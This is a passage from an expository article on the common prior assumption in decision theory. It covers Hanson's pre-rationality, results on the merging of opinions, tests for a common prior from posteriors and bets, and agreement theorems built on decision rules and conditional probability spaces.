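2. If nature had swapped the priors, astronomer 1's would have been 0.3. The pre-prior must therefore give an open universe probability 0.3 on the swapped assignment.
3. Since 0.8 and 0.3 are different, astronomer 1 must think that the assignment of priors is correlated with the universe's being open.
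4. The same reasoning applies to astronomer 2 with the numbers reversed, so the two must disagree about the direction of the correlation.

Bayes' rule then gives the probability that each astronomer must assign to the actual assignment in each kind of universe.

| | P(open), actual assignment | P(open), swapped assignment | P(actual assignment) if open | P(actual assignment) if closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
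| Astronomer 1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 8/11 | 2/9 |
| Astronomer 2 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 3/11 | 7/9 |

Each astronomer must believe that they are more likely to be assigned the higher prior probability of an open universe when the universe really is open. Each thinks that their own prior tracks the truth, and that the other's does so only through its correlation with their own. A shared pre-prior would have to give an open universe a probability of both 0.8 and 0.3, conditional on the same assignment of priors, which is impossible. Even a single astronomer who thought the assignment had nothing to do with whether the universe is open would violate pre-rationality, since 0.8 would have to equal 0.3.

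Before learning the assignment, each astronomer's pre-prior gives an open universe probability 0.55, the average of 0.8 and 0.3. *Superconditioning* (2024) shows that a shift from an earlier probability distribution to a set of possible later ones can be represented as conditioning exactly when the distributions satisfy a general form of the reflection principle. Under that principle, the earlier probabilities are weighted averages of the later ones, as they are here. For a pre-rational agent, then, receiving a prior is formally like receiving evidence.

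### Genes, upbringing and luck

Ordinary explanations of why people's priors differ do not provide the correlations that the astronomers need. A child might have an equal chance of inheriting a gene for optimism or one for pessimism, and a sibling would independently have the same chances. Mendel's rules treat siblings alike and work the same way whatever the size of the universe. Hanson concludes that someone who accepts these rules cannot let individual differences in inherited optimism affect their prior. An attitude that the whole species inherited might be acceptable, but it could not explain why two people's priors differ.

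Hanson makes the same argument about upbringing. Children may acquire priors by copying the adults around them, but standard theories of this copying give little reason to think that some children are better at copying whichever attitudes are true. Some might learn more from the adults, but that would be a difference in information. The argument holds even though we learn about genetics and culture long after acquiring a prior, because the pre-rationality condition still applies after we condition both sides on what we have learned since. The condition would also apply to a machine with a prior, with training as the process that produced that prior.

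Aaronson, in *The Complexity of Agreement*, reaches a similar position by tracing priors back through time. If two people's priors differ because they had different kindergarten teachers, their priors were the same before kindergarten, and what they have now are posteriors. Repeating this for every influence leaves only their DNA. Aaronson asks how much confidence you should have in an opinion if you would have held the opposite one with different genes. This argument makes it harder to treat a prior as needing no explanation, though it does not prove that a common starting point exists.

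The best objection to Hanson is that pre-rationality requires agents to accept any prior they might have had as the right response to having been given that prior. *Re-understanding Robin Hanson's Pre-Rationality* reproduces a discussion in which someone expects that a childhood in the Dark Ages would have given them much less rational beliefs, and says that this other self would have been mistaken. Pre-rationality rules out that judgment. Hanson replies that a person who thinks "if a crazy person had programmed me, I would have crazy beliefs" is indeed not pre-rational, but that he meant to show that non-crazy people who commonly believe each other to be non-crazy do not agree to disagree.

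Without this requirement, pre-rationality would apply only to the priors that were actually assigned, and the astronomers could have different priors without disputing where those priors came from. Astronomer 1 could give an open universe probability 0.8 under both assignments, and astronomer 2 could give it 0.3 under both. Both would regard the assignment as a lottery unrelated to the universe. Each would think they had happened to receive the right prior, and that they would have been wrong if the priors had been swapped.

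These astronomers have consistent probabilities, and no set of bets would guarantee them a loss, because the imaginary earlier selves whose opinions they reject never bet. But their position would also allow the victim of the brain probe to keep the altered prior and feel lucky to have it. Hanson's argument therefore shows that people who keep different priors must claim either that their priors had a special origin or that they were lucky. It does not show that different priors are inconsistent, and it leaves open whether a rational person can claim luck without independent evidence.

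### Whether shared evidence is enough

Differences between priors would matter less if evidence always removed them. According to Aumann in 1987, Savage liked to point out that after enough observations all "reasonable" priors lead to similar conclusions. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a strong result of this kind in 1962.

Suppose two agents watch the same unending sequence of observations, update by conditioning, and initially give positive probability to exactly the same events. Blackwell and Dubins proved that the largest difference between the agents' probabilities for any event concerning future observations shrinks to zero as observations accumulate, except on a set of sequences to which both agents initially gave probability zero. Both agents can therefore be certain in advance that their forecasts will merge.

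The two people with uniform and Beta(8, 2) priors on a coin's bias satisfy the condition, and their estimates converge as they watch more tosses. Someone who is certain that the coin is fair does not satisfy it with either of them. That person is certain that the proportion of heads will settle at exactly 1/2, and the uniform prior gives this event probability zero. If 70% of the tosses land heads, the estimate of the person with the uniform prior will approach 0.70, while the estimate of the person certain of fairness will stay at 0.50 forever.

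The condition requires the agents to agree completely about what is impossible, though not to share a prior. The theorem puts no limit on how long their opinions take to merge, and traders can make or lose money before then. It also applies only to predictions of what the agents will observe. Hédoin adds that even when people judge the chances of repeated natural events, they rely on tacit beliefs about whether the causes will remain stable, so their probabilities converge only under rather special conditions.

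Daron Acemoglu, Victor Chernozhukov and Muhamet Yildiz later showed how slight uncertainty about what evidence means can prevent agreement. In a simplified version of their model, two agents give a claim probability 1/2 and then see an endless series of reports, each either "true" or "false". The reports' accuracy is the chance that any one is correct. Agent 1 is 99% sure that the accuracy is between 69.5% and 70.5%, and spreads the remaining 1% evenly over all values from 0 to 100%. Agent 2 has the same kind of distribution, but is 99% sure that the accuracy is between 70.5% and 71.5%.

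Suppose 70% of the reports say "true". Then either the claim is true and the reports are 70% accurate, or it is false and they are 30% accurate. Agent 1 considers 70% accuracy about 9,900 times as plausible as 30%, so it becomes almost certain that the claim is true. Agent 2 expected neither figure and considers them equally plausible, so its probability returns to 1/2. More reports will not resolve the disagreement, because both agents already know what proportion say "true".

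Before any reports arrive, agent 1 is 99% sure that they will settle the question for agent 1 and leave agent 2's probability at 1/2, and agent 2 is equally sure of the reverse. Reducing the 1% of doubt to one in a million would still leave agent 2's probability at 1/2. But if agent 1 were certain that the accuracy was exactly 70%, and agent 2 were certain that it was exactly 71%, both would become convinced that the claim was true. Acemoglu and colleagues show that whether vanishingly small doubts prevent agreement depends on how the agents distribute those doubts over the possible accuracies.

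The example is compatible with Blackwell and Dubins's theorem. Both agents give positive probability to the same sequences of reports, and both come to expect that 70% of future reports will say "true". But they never observe whether the claim is true, so their forecasts of the reports can merge while their opinions about the claim do not. They could agree if they had a different kind of evidence, such as many past reports from the same source about claims that both can check. From these they could learn whether the source is right 70% of the time or 30%.

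## How to tell from posteriors alone whether a common prior exists

Anyone who argues about whether people should share a prior assumes that they have priors. Usually, though, we can observe only people's present opinions, including their opinions about one another's opinions. Gul (1998), in *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View*, objected that if a model starts from present opinions alone, the "priors" in it refer to nothing. Some economists have answered by stating and testing the common-prior assumption in terms of posteriors only.

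### Priors without an earlier stage

Bonanno and Nehring (1996), in *How to Make Sense of the Common Prior Assumption under Incomplete Information*, reproduce an example of Gul's. Agent 1 knows that it is raining, while agent 2 assigns probability 0.4 to rain. Agent 1 thinks agent 2's probability is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.5. It is common knowledge that agent 1 knows whether it is raining and considers these two values equally likely. Representing these beliefs takes four states, and the true state is t.

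| State | Raining? | Agent 1's cell | Agent 1's probability for the state | Agent 2's cell | Agent 2's probability for the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| t | yes | {t, b} | 0.5 | {t, c} | 0.4 |
| b | yes | {t, b} | 0.5 | {b, d} | 0.5 |
| c | no | {c, d} | 0.5 | {t, c} | 0.6 |
| d | no | {c, d} | 0.5 | {b, d} | 0.5 |

The model includes state b because agent 1 thinks agent 2's probability might be 0.5, and state c because agent 2 thinks it might be dry. Both agents know that d is not the actual state, but agent 2 could not rule it out at b, and agent 1 could not at c.

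Gul distinguished two readings of such a model. On the first, the agents had opinions about all four states at some earlier time, before either had learned anything. On the second, only t describes the world, and the other states are used only to record what the agents believe about each other. There need never have been a time when anyone wondered which of the four was true. Hédoin quotes Gul's conclusion that priors on this second reading are "artifacts of a notational device". The first reading gives the priors a meaning, but the agents need not have had the same earlier opinions or known each other's. In *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View*, Gul called this first reading "distinctively non-Bayesian".

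Aumann replied in 1998 that the earlier stage need not have happened. He wrote that axiomatic theories regularly depend on "hypothetical, artificial situations that never existed". To prove that a common prior exists, he first imagines that both agents lose all their information, which by assumption leaves them with the same distribution. Agent 1 and then agent 2 get their actual information back, and each conditions that distribution on what it learns.

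On this account, a prior is what an agent would think if it knew nothing. But the agents in Gul's example may never have been in that position, and the proof provides no way to tell from their current beliefs whether they would agree if they were.

Bonanno and Nehring do not use the imaginary stage. They start with the case where both agents' beliefs are entirely common knowledge. A common prior then exists exactly when the beliefs are the same. When only some aspects of those beliefs are common knowledge, Bonanno and Nehring propose that those aspects should be the same.

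Aumann's theorem compares only the probabilities of events, which is not enough to tell whether a common prior exists. In Gul's example, the agents have no common prior, but both agents' probabilities are common knowledge only for trivial events, so they cannot openly disagree about the probability of any event.

Bonanno and Nehring define an aspect of belief as any function that assigns a value to each probability distribution, provided that whenever two distributions have the same value, every mixture of them has that value too. Examples are the probability of rain, the expected amount of rain, and the best thing to wear given one's preferences. The condition excludes features such as how certain a person is, because an even mixture of being certain of rain and being certain of no rain is complete uncertainty. If one person has looked out of the window and another has not, it can be common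 knowledge that only the first is certain about the weather, but this is a difference in information, not a disagreement.

Two agents are in Comprehensive Agreement if, whenever both agents' values for some aspect of belief are common knowledge, those values are the same. Bonanno and Nehring proved that this is equivalent to having a common prior. Assuming that two people have a common prior therefore means assuming that they do not openly disagree about anything, which is a claim about their present beliefs.

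### Every prior an agent could have had

An agent's type at a state is its whole posterior distribution over states there. In Gul's example, agent 1 has two types, one for each cell. Listing the states in the order t, b, c, d, they are (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0.5, 0.5). Samet (1998), in *Common Priors and Separation of Convex Sets*, observed that the priors that could have led to an agent's types are exactly the weighted averages of those types. If agent 1's first cell has weight w and agent 2's cell {t, c} has weight v, their possible priors are:

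- agent 1: (0.5w, 0.5w, 0.5(1 − w), 0.5(1 − w))
- agent 2: (0.4v, 0.5(1 − v), 0.6v, 0.5(1 − v))

An agent's possible priors are the weighted averages of its types, which are the posteriors it would hold in each cell. As in Hellman's measure of prior distance, the weights don't affect the posteriors, so even an ideal Bayesian with more than one cell has infinitely many possible priors. Its present opinion is one of them, because putting all the weight on the current type gives that opinion.

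Hellman and Pintér (2024), in *Three Variations on Money Pump, Common Prior, and Trade*, defend this definition of a prior for models with finitely many states. They require that an agent's prior and types not expose it to a money pump, a series of trades that the agent accepts and that together lose it money whatever happens. They prove that only weighted averages of the types meet this requirement.

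One published example has three states. The agent will learn whether the true state is in {1, 2} or is 3, and in the first case it will give state 1 probability 0.9 and state 2 probability 0.1. The distribution (0.1, 0, 0.9) cannot be the agent's prior, because it gives state 1 some probability and state 2 none, which no weighted average of the two possible posteriors does. Yet its probability for any event lies between the lowest and highest probabilities that the agent might later give that event.

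Suppose the agent starts with this distribution, and a trader offers it a contract that pays it 95 cents in state 1 but loses it $9.05 in state 2 and 5 cents in state 3. The agent values the contract at 5 cents, so it will pay 4 cents for it. Whichever cell the agent then learns the state is in, it expects to lose 5 cents on the contract, so it will pay another 4 cents to get rid of it, for a certain loss of 8 cents.

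A common prior exists when the agents' sets of possible priors overlap. In Gul's example, agent 1's types require t and b to be equally likely, and c and d to be equally likely. Agent 2's type in {b, d} requires b and d to be equally likely, so a common prior would have to give all four states the same probability. But agent 2's type in {t, c} requires c to be one and a half times as likely as t, so no common prior exists.

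The same use of ratios explains why two agents can share at most one prior within a common-knowledge cell, even if each has infinitely many possible priors. Samet (1996) proved this in *Common Priors and Markov Chains* for finite models in which every agent gives positive probability to each state in its current cell. Each type fixes the ratios between the probabilities of the states in one cell, and a chain of overlapping cells links any two states in the common-knowledge cell, so all the ratios are fixed. A common prior exists there if the ratios multiply to 1 around every loop of states. In Gul's example, going from t to b to d to c and back to t gives 1 × 1 × 1 × 2/3 = 2/3, so no common prior exists.

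### Bets that every agent wants

Conflicting ratios allow a trade that both agents want. Let Y be a ticket that pays nothing at t, 22 cents at b, 20 cents at c and 2 cents at d. Agent 1 expects (0 + 22)/2 = 11 cents in one cell and (20 + 2)/2 = 11 cents in the other. Agent 2 expects 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 20 = 12 cents in one cell and (22 + 2)/2 = 12 cents in the other. So it is common knowledge that agent 1 values the ticket at 11 cents and agent 2 values it at 12. If agent 1 sells it to agent 2 for 11.5 cents, each expects to gain half a cent, whatever the state. Neither learns anything from the other's willingness to trade, since the other would be willing in every state.

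These agents cannot openly disagree by more than they do about Y, relative to the amounts at stake. Hellman's prior distance between them is 1/22, or about 0.045. Rescaling Y's payments to run from $0 to $1 gives expectations of 50 and about 54.5 cents, which differ by exactly 1/22 of a dollar.

A finite model has a common prior if and only if there is no bet from which every agent, in every state, expects a strictly positive gain. A bet here is a set of payments to the agents that sum to zero in every state. Stephen Morris and Yossi Feinberg independently proved versions of this theorem in the 1990s, and Samet later gave a short geometric proof.

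One direction follows from the averaging argument in Aumann's theorem. An agent that expects a gain in every cell also expects one under the common prior. But the payments sum to zero in every state, so the agents' expectations under that prior also sum to zero and cannot all be positive.

For the other direction, each distribution over the four states can be drawn as a point in a tetrahedron, with each corner representing certainty of one state. Agent 1's possible priors form a line segment, and so do agent 2's. If the segments do not touch, there is no common prior, and a plane fits between them. The plane corresponds to a ticket and a price, with the ticket's expected value above the price for distributions on one side and below it for those on the other. One agent will therefore always want to buy at that price and the other will always want to sell. With finitely many states, finding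 either a common prior or such a bet is a linear-programming problem, which a computer can solve exactly.

With more than two agents, it is not enough to test them in pairs. Suppose there are three states, x, y and z. Agent A can recognise x, and otherwise thinks y twice as likely as z. Agent B can recognise y, and otherwise thinks z twice as likely as x. Agent C can recognise z, and otherwise thinks x twice as likely as y. Any two of them have a common prior. For A and B, it gives x, y and z probabilities of 1/7, 4/7 and 2/7. But the three together would need y to be twice as likely as z, z twice as likely as x, and x twice as likely as y, which is impossible. They would all accept this bet:

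| State | Payment to A | Payment to B | Payment to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | −3 | 2 |
| y | 2 | 1 | −3 |
| z | −3 | 2 | 1 |

Each agent expects to gain 1 in the state it recognises and 1/3 otherwise. Bonanno and Nehring are less comfortable with the test in this form, because two agents who trade Y disagree about the value of a single thing, while A, B and C each assess a different set of payments. They doubt that this condition can be explained as equality of beliefs, and so question whether it makes sense without an imaginary earlier stage.

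The test can also miss a conflict if the model contains states unrelated to it. If Gul's example had a fifth state, e, that both agents would recognise at once, a distribution that gives e probability 1 would count as a common prior, because conditioning doesn't constrain posteriors in cells with probability zero. The agents' opinions at t would be the same as before. Morris's version of the theorem avoids this problem by requiring a common prior that gives every type positive probability. Such a prior exists if and only if there is no bet from which nobody ever expects to lose and somebody sometimes expects to gain. The sale of Y, with no payments at e, is such a bet, so it rules out a prior of this kind. The other solution is to test only the common-knowledge cell that contains the true state.

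False beliefs cause a similar difficulty. In an example from Bonanno and Nehring, a game theorist knows that the name is spelled "Harsanyi", while someone else is certain that it is spelled "Harsaniy" and that both of them believe this. The two are in Comprehensive Agreement, because the second person does not know that they disagree. They also have a common prior in the weak sense, which gives probability 1 to an imaginary state where the spelling is "Harsaniy" and both believe it. Bonanno and Nehring therefore define a stronger common prior, which must give the true state positive probability. They prove that two agents have one exactly when they are in Comprehensive Agreement, neither has a false belief, and it is common belief that neither does.

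Bonanno and Nehring also apply their definition to one person's opinions at different times, treating each date as a separate agent. If the person never forgets, a common prior across dates amounts to updating by conditioning. If the person does forget, there is "no well-defined prior to update on", but we can still ask whether their earlier and later opinions are in Comprehensive Agreement.

### Averaging opinions about opinions

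A second test, from Samet's 1996 paper, uses only the agents' expectations of each other's expectations. For any quantity, the test starts with agent 1's expectation of it in each state, then takes agent 2's expectation of that expectation, then agent 1's expectation of the result, and so on. Samet proved that these numbers converge to a value that is the same throughout a common-knowledge cell. The cell has a common prior if and only if, for every quantity, this value does not depend on the order in which the agents' expectations are taken.

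For a quantity that is 1 at t and 0 elsewhere, Gul's example gives these values at t, b, c and d:

| | Agent 1 goes first | Agent 2 goes first |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| After one turn | 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 | 0.4, 0, 0.4, 0 |
| After two turns | 0.2, 0.25, 0.2, 0.25 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 |
| After three turns | 0.225, 0.225, 0.225, 0.225 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 |

The values settle at 0.225 if agent 1 goes first and at 0.2 if agent 2 does, so there is no common prior.

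The test works because replacing a quantity with an agent's expectation of it does not change its average under any of that agent's priors. If the agents have a common prior, the average under that prior therefore stays the same at every step. Once the values are the same in every state, they must equal that average, whichever agent went first. The test also recovers the common prior if there is one, because applying it to a quantity that is 1 in one state and 0 in all others gives that state's prior probability.

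Aumann's theorem is a special case. If agent 1's posterior for an event is q1 in every state and agent 2's is q2, the values settle immediately, at q1 if agent 1 goes first and at q2 if agent 2 does. With a common prior, q1 and q2 must be equal.

Samet notes that it is enough to test the single states, because every other quantity is a weighted sum of them. Testing one larger event may not be enough. For the event {t, b}, that it is raining, both orders give 0.45, even though these agents have no common prior. Agent 1 always knows whether it is raining, so its first turn changes nothing, and the two orders are the same from then on. With two agents, testing an event cannot reveal a conflict if one of them always knows whether it has happened.

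### What a finite number of answers can reveal

These tests require every agent's type at every state in the common-knowledge cell, but someone who interviews the agents at state t learns only what they think at t. The interviewer can ask agent 1 for its probability of rain, its opinion about agent 2's probability, its opinion about agent 2's opinion of agent 1's, and so on. Lipman points out that the complete, infinite list of answers determines whether a common prior exists. But by his theorem on finite models, answers up to any finite level can rule out a common prior only if they show that one agent gives positive probability to something another gives probability zero. For example, an agent might be certain that an asset has a low value and also certain that the other agent gives a low value probability zero.

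Lipman's example of two people with posteriors of 2/3 and 1/3 shows how this affects the betting test. Suppose the first person owns an asset that is worth $1 if the event happens and $2 if it does not. The owner expects it to be worth $1.33 and the other person expects $1.67, so both would like to trade at $1.50. Without a common prior, it is common knowledge that both want to trade. In Lipman's matching model with a common prior, both still want to trade and know this about each other up to any chosen level, but it is not common knowledge. Economists already knew that the theorem against speculative trade fails if people have different priors, or if they have only finitely many levels of knowledge, and Lipman remarks that these are "the same result".

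The averaging test has the same limit. By Lipman's theorem, agents with a common prior can give the same answers as the agents in Gul's example up to the thousandth level. Averages computed from those answers would be 0.225 for one order and 0.2 for the other at every turn. The two averages could begin to converge only beyond the thousandth level.

It also follows that any pattern of beliefs is arbitrarily close to one with a common prior, if two patterns count as close when they match up to a high finite level. Lipman warns that this doesn't make different priors unimportant, because people whose beliefs are close in this sense can behave very differently.

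A tester can get around the limit by having the agents announce their opinions publicly, which makes the opinions common knowledge without any need to ask about higher-order beliefs. The tester can also control what each agent learns and record its probabilities in every case, as an experimenter can do with a language model by changing its prompt. This produces the complete table of types that the tests need, but the table describes what the agents believe about each other only if they know the table too. If they do not know it and have no common prior, there is still a bet that each would accept in every case, but they may not be aware that they disagree.

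### Infinite state spaces

With infinitely many states, a common prior can fail to exist even though no ratios conflict. Suppose the states are numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. Agent 1 learns either that the state is 0 or which of the pairs {1, 2}, {3, 4}, … contains the true state. Agent 2 learns which of the pairs {0, 1}, {2, 3}, … contains it. When an agent learns a pair, they assign probability 1/2 to each state in it. A common prior would have to give every state the same probability, but infinitely many equal probabilities cannot sum to 1.

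The betting test still works in this case. Suppose that in state n, agent 2 pays agent 1 2 − 1/2ⁿ dollars if n is even, and agent 1 pays agent 2 that amount if n is odd. The payment rises with n but always stays below $2. In each of its pairs, an agent receives money in the higher-numbered state and pays slightly less in the lower one, so it expects to gain. Agent 1 also gains $1 in state 0.

Infinite models, though, can lack both a common prior and a bet from which everyone always expects to gain. Feinberg found examples, and the theorem holds only under further conditions on the state space. Hellman and Pintér (2025) show in *Consistent Beliefs without Common Prior* that Morris's version is more robust. They define a condition on the agents' types called strong consistency, which in finite models is the same as having a common prior that gives every type positive probability. In any model,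 finite or infinite, beliefs are strongly consistent if and only if there is no bet from which nobody ever expects to lose and somebody sometimes expects to gain. This holds whether or not probabilities must add up over infinitely many separate events.

In infinite models, however, it may be impossible to express this condition as the existence of a shared prior. Hellman and Pintér construct two models with exactly the same set of shared priors, but only one of the models allows a bet of this kind. The shared priors therefore do not determine whether the agents' beliefs are consistent, so Hellman and Pintér prefer to speak of consistent beliefs instead of common priors. Their result supports Gul's doubts about the prior stage, since in such models a shared prior may not work even as a convenient fiction. But we can still ask whether the agents, given their current beliefs, would all accept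 some bet.

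## Agreement theorems without a prior or without probabilities

Aumann's proof uses each agent's prior to average that agent's posteriors over the common-knowledge cell P, and the two averages are equal because the agents share the prior. Anything else that allows this averaging and makes the results equal will also rule out open disagreement. Several theorems use a substitute for the common prior, and some of them don't involve probabilities.

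### Decision rules

In the 1980s, Jonathan Cave and Michael Bacharach independently replaced posteriors with decisions. A decision rule D assigns a decision to every non-empty event F. D(F) is what to do if all you know is that the true state is in F. The decision may be a probability, an action or the name of a suspect. Cave and Bacharach assumed two things:

- The agents are like-minded, meaning that they follow the same rule and so would make the same decision given the same information.
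- The rule is union-consistent, meaning that if it gives the same decision on two disjoint events, it gives that decision on their union.

Bacharach called union consistency the sure-thing principle, after an example of Savage's. *The impossibility of agreeing to disagree* (Samet, 2022) recounts the example. A businessman would buy a property if he knew that the Democrat would win the next election, and would also buy it if he knew the Republican would. He should therefore buy it even though he doesn't know who will win.

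To prove agreement, suppose it is common knowledge that agent 1's decision is d1 and agent 2's is d2. P is a union of disjoint cells of agent 1, and D gives d1 on each of them. Applying union consistency one cell at a time gives D(P) = d1. P is also a union of agent 2's cells, so D(P) = d2 by the same argument. Since D gives only one decision for P, d1 = d2.

Aumann's theorem is the special case in which D(F) = p(A | F), as Bonanno and Nehring point out in a 1997 survey. This rule is union-consistent for any prior, so a common prior is needed only to make the agents like-minded. The proof uses like-mindedness only at P, which corresponds to the weaker condition p1(A | P) = p2(A | P) from the two-prior version of Aumann's proof.

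Some union-consistent rules need no probabilities. Suppose two cautious traders each value an asset at the least it could pay, given what they know. If the least it could pay is $3 in each of two events, it is also $3 in their union. The traders' valuations must therefore be equal if they are common knowledge.

Bacharach illustrated the theorem with two detectives, Alice and Bob, who trained at the same police school and separately investigate the same murder. The night before they must make an arrest, they tell each other whom they plan to arrest but reveal no clues. If the rule they learned at police school is union-consistent, they must plan to arrest the same person once their plans are common knowledge.

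### Comparing confidence

Some ordinary ways of reporting an opinion are not union-consistent. Suppose two agents share a prior that gives each answer to a yes-or-no question probability 1/2. Agent 1 sees the result of a test with two equally likely results. The probability of "yes" is 0.7 after one result and 0.3 after the other. Agent 2 sees nothing.

Each agent then states its confidence in the most likely answer. Agent 1's confidence is 0.7 whatever the test result, because a probability of 0.3 for "yes" means 0.7 for "no". Agent 2's confidence is 0.5. These confidences are common knowledge but differ, even though the agents have a common prior and have conditioned it correctly. The rule fails union consistency because it gives 0.7 on each of agent 1's two cells but 0.5 on their union.

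This does not contradict Aumann's theorem, because agent 1's probability for "yes" is not common knowledge. Agent 2 cannot tell whether it is 0.7 or 0.3. If agent 1 says which answer it favours, agent 2 will become 70% confident in that answer too. A lasting difference in confidence is therefore evidence of different priors only if each agent also knows which answer the other favours.

Bonanno and Nehring give a related example. A quantity is equally likely to be 1 or 3, and only agent 2 knows which. It is common knowledge that agent 1's expectation is 2 and that agent 2's is not. The report "my expectation is not 2" is true in each of agent 2's cells but would be false if agent 2 knew only the union of those cells.

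### Information that nobody could have

Yoram Moses and Gal Nachum objected in 1990 that the proof applies the decision rule to information that no agent could have. In their example, one of three suspects (A, B and C) has committed a murder, and two detectives follow the same instructions. A detective who knows the culprit indicts that suspect. A detective who has cleared exactly one suspect arrests whichever of the other two comes first in the alphabet. A detective who has cleared nobody makes no arrest.

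Columbo has cleared one suspect, either B or C, and Maigret has no clues. Representing this takes four states:

| State | Culprit | Suspect Columbo has cleared | Columbo's plan | Maigret's plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | C | arrest A | no arrest |
| 2 | B | C | arrest A | no arrest |
| 3 | A | B | arrest A | no arrest |
| 4 | C | B | arrest A | no arrest |

Columbo's cells are {1, 2} and {3, 4}, and Maigret's only cell contains all four states. Each man's plan is the same in every state, so both plans are common knowledge, but Columbo's plan differs from Maigret's.

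The instructions violate union consistency because {1, 2} and {3, 4} are disjoint in the full state space, and Columbo would arrest A on each but nobody on their union. We miss this violation if we list only the remaining suspects. Columbo would arrest A if the suspects were A and B, or if they were A and C, but these sets overlap, so union consistency doesn't apply to them.

The example therefore doesn't contradict the theorem, but Moses and Nachum questioned whether union consistency is a reasonable requirement here. The requirement concerns what Columbo should do if he knows only that the state is 1, 2, 3 or 4. He would then know that he had cleared B or C, but not which one. Someone who knows what he knows could not be in that position. Bonanno and Nehring quote Moses and Nachum's conclusion that combining an agent's different states of knowledge "does not result in a state of knowledge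 at all".

Like-mindedness has the same problem, because it requires Columbo to make a decision on Maigret's information, which is this impossible union. Tarbush (2013), in *Agreeing on decisions*, reports that Moses and Nachum gave a general proof that an agent's information can never be a union of several of its cells, and that an agent can never have another agent's information unless the other agent's cell is also one of its own.

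This difficulty is easy to miss when there is a prior, because the prior gives A a probability conditional on any event that has positive probability, whether or not anyone could learn exactly that event. Bonanno and Nehring compare the objection to Gul's criticism of priors that do not correspond to any actual stage of belief. Without a prior, a claim about what an agent would decide given P needs some other justification.

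Tarbush finds this reason in counterfactuals. On his reading, the sure-thing principle is that someone who would make the same decision whatever they learned would also make it if they knew less. He therefore adds states in which an agent knows less. For each agent and each union of that agent's cells, he makes a copy of every state. In the copies of states inside the union, the agent thinks that the true state could be any of the originals in that union. Maigret and Columbo's four states get 16 copies this way. The agents have false beliefs in the copies, since they think they are in one of the original states. But the decision rule now applies only to beliefs that an agent has somewhere in the model, and Tarbush proves an agreement theorem for such models. Aumann and Hart's *Agreeing on Decisions* also gives a formulation that avoids the flaw.

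### Following someone who knows more

In 2010, Samet replied to the objection by comparing two agents in one state instead of one agent in two states. He showed that, in a partition model, an agent never knows strictly less in one state than in another. If an agent knows a fact in state 1 but not in state 2, then in state 2 it knows that it does not know the fact, and it cannot know this in state 1, where it does know the fact. However, one agent can know strictly less than another in the same state.

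Under Samet's interpersonal sure-thing principle, if you know that someone knows everything you know, and you know their decision, you should make the same decision. Suppose Bob goes home at five every day, while Alice, who shares his evidence, keeps working into the night. If Bob knows that Alice plans to arrest the butler, he should plan to arrest the butler too. Maigret violates the principle because he makes no arrest, even though he knows that Columbo plans to arrest A and knows at least as much as he does.

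The principle isn't enough to guarantee agreement, because it doesn't cover agents who each know something the other does not. Suppose two people each see a different coin, and one always announces "match" while the other always announces "no match". Their decisions are common knowledge and differ, but neither knows that the other is better informed, so neither violates the principle.

Samet therefore adds a condition called expandability, which requires that a third agent who knows no more than either of the others can be added and given decisions that still satisfy the principle. In Samet's version of the story, the new agent is Detective E. P. Dummy, whose only source of information is television. The original agents' decisions must stay the same, which is plausible because Dummy knows nothing that they don't.

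In the proof of agreement, Dummy knows only what is common knowledge between the original agents. If their decisions are common knowledge, Dummy knows both decisions and that both agents know at least as much as he does. The principle then requires him to make the same decision as agent 1 and the same decision as agent 2, so the agents' decisions must be the same. The two people with the coins fail the condition, because Dummy cannot announce both "match" and "no match".

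Dummy's information really is P, so this proof never applies a rule to impossible information. But it assumes that following a better-informed agent makes sense for the decision being made. In the confidence example, agent 2 knows that agent 1 is better informed and has a confidence of 0.7, but cannot reasonably adopt that confidence because it does not know which answer to be confident in.

Samet later found a necessary and sufficient condition for agreement. Suppose agent 1 makes the same decision in several of its cells, and agent 2 makes the same decision in several of its own. The condition requires the two decisions to match if the facts agent 1 knows in all of those cells are exactly the facts agent 2 knows in all of those cells of its own. The reasoning is that whatever changes from cell to cell must be irrelevant to the decision. Because the condition is equivalent to the impossibility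 of open disagreement, it provides no independent reason to expect agreement. It does show that this impossibility is a version of the sure-thing principle, and it applies even to agents who do not always know what they do not know.

### Conditional probabilities without a single prior

Another approach keeps probabilities but starts with conditional ones. Alfréd Rényi introduced conditional probability spaces in 1955, and *Conditional Probability Spaces and the Structure of Agreement* (Yang and Brandenburger, 2026) uses them to prove an agreement theorem.

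A conditional probability space consists of a family of non-empty conditioning events and a probability distribution p_G for each event G in the family. At first sight, this describes a language model, which gives a distribution for each prompt. But the distributions must meet two requirements:

- Concentration: p_G(G) = 1, so the agent is certain of whatever it conditions on.
- The chain rule: if E is contained in F and F is contained in G, where F and G are conditioning events, then p_G(E) = p_G(F) p_F(E).

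When p_G(F) is positive, dividing the chain rule by it gives the usual formula for conditional probability. When p_G(F) is zero, the chain rule does not restrict p_F, so an agent can be certain of state d given the whole state space and still assign definite probabilities to the other states given that the state is not d.

Yang and Brandenburger assume that the state space Ω is finite, that each agent's conditioning events cover it, and that unions and non-empty intersections of conditioning events are also conditioning events. Ω is therefore a conditioning event itself, so each agent has an overall distribution, p_Ω. But the agent may still lack a single distribution from which all its opinions follow. Rényi showed in 1956 that such a family of conditional probabilities always comes from an ordered list of measures, with each conditioning event taking its probabilities from the one measure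 that gives it a positive, finite value. Yang and Brandenburger's theorem therefore does not cover an agent whose conditional probabilities violate the chain rule.

In this framework, an agent's information at a state is the smallest of its conditioning events that contains the state. These smallest events need not form a partition. An agent is certain of an event if it gives the event probability 1, and common certainty is like common knowledge, but with certainty in place of knowledge. The theorem uses three further conditions:

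- Certainty reflection: an agent that gives an event probability q is certain that it gives the event probability q.
- 1-closedness: if an agent gives probability 1 to part of a conditioning event, that part is also one of the agent's conditioning events.
- Local consistency: given the smallest event that contains the true state and is a conditioning event for both agents, the two agents have the same probabilities.

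Suppose both agents satisfy certainty reflection and 1-closedness, and local consistency holds at the true state. If it is common certainty at that state that Alice assigns probability q_A to an event E and Bob assigns it probability q_B, then q_A = q_B. The proof has four steps.

1. If an agent is certain of an event that contains the true state, 1-closedness implies that the agent's information lies wholly inside the event. Otherwise, the part inside would be a smaller conditioning event containing the true state.
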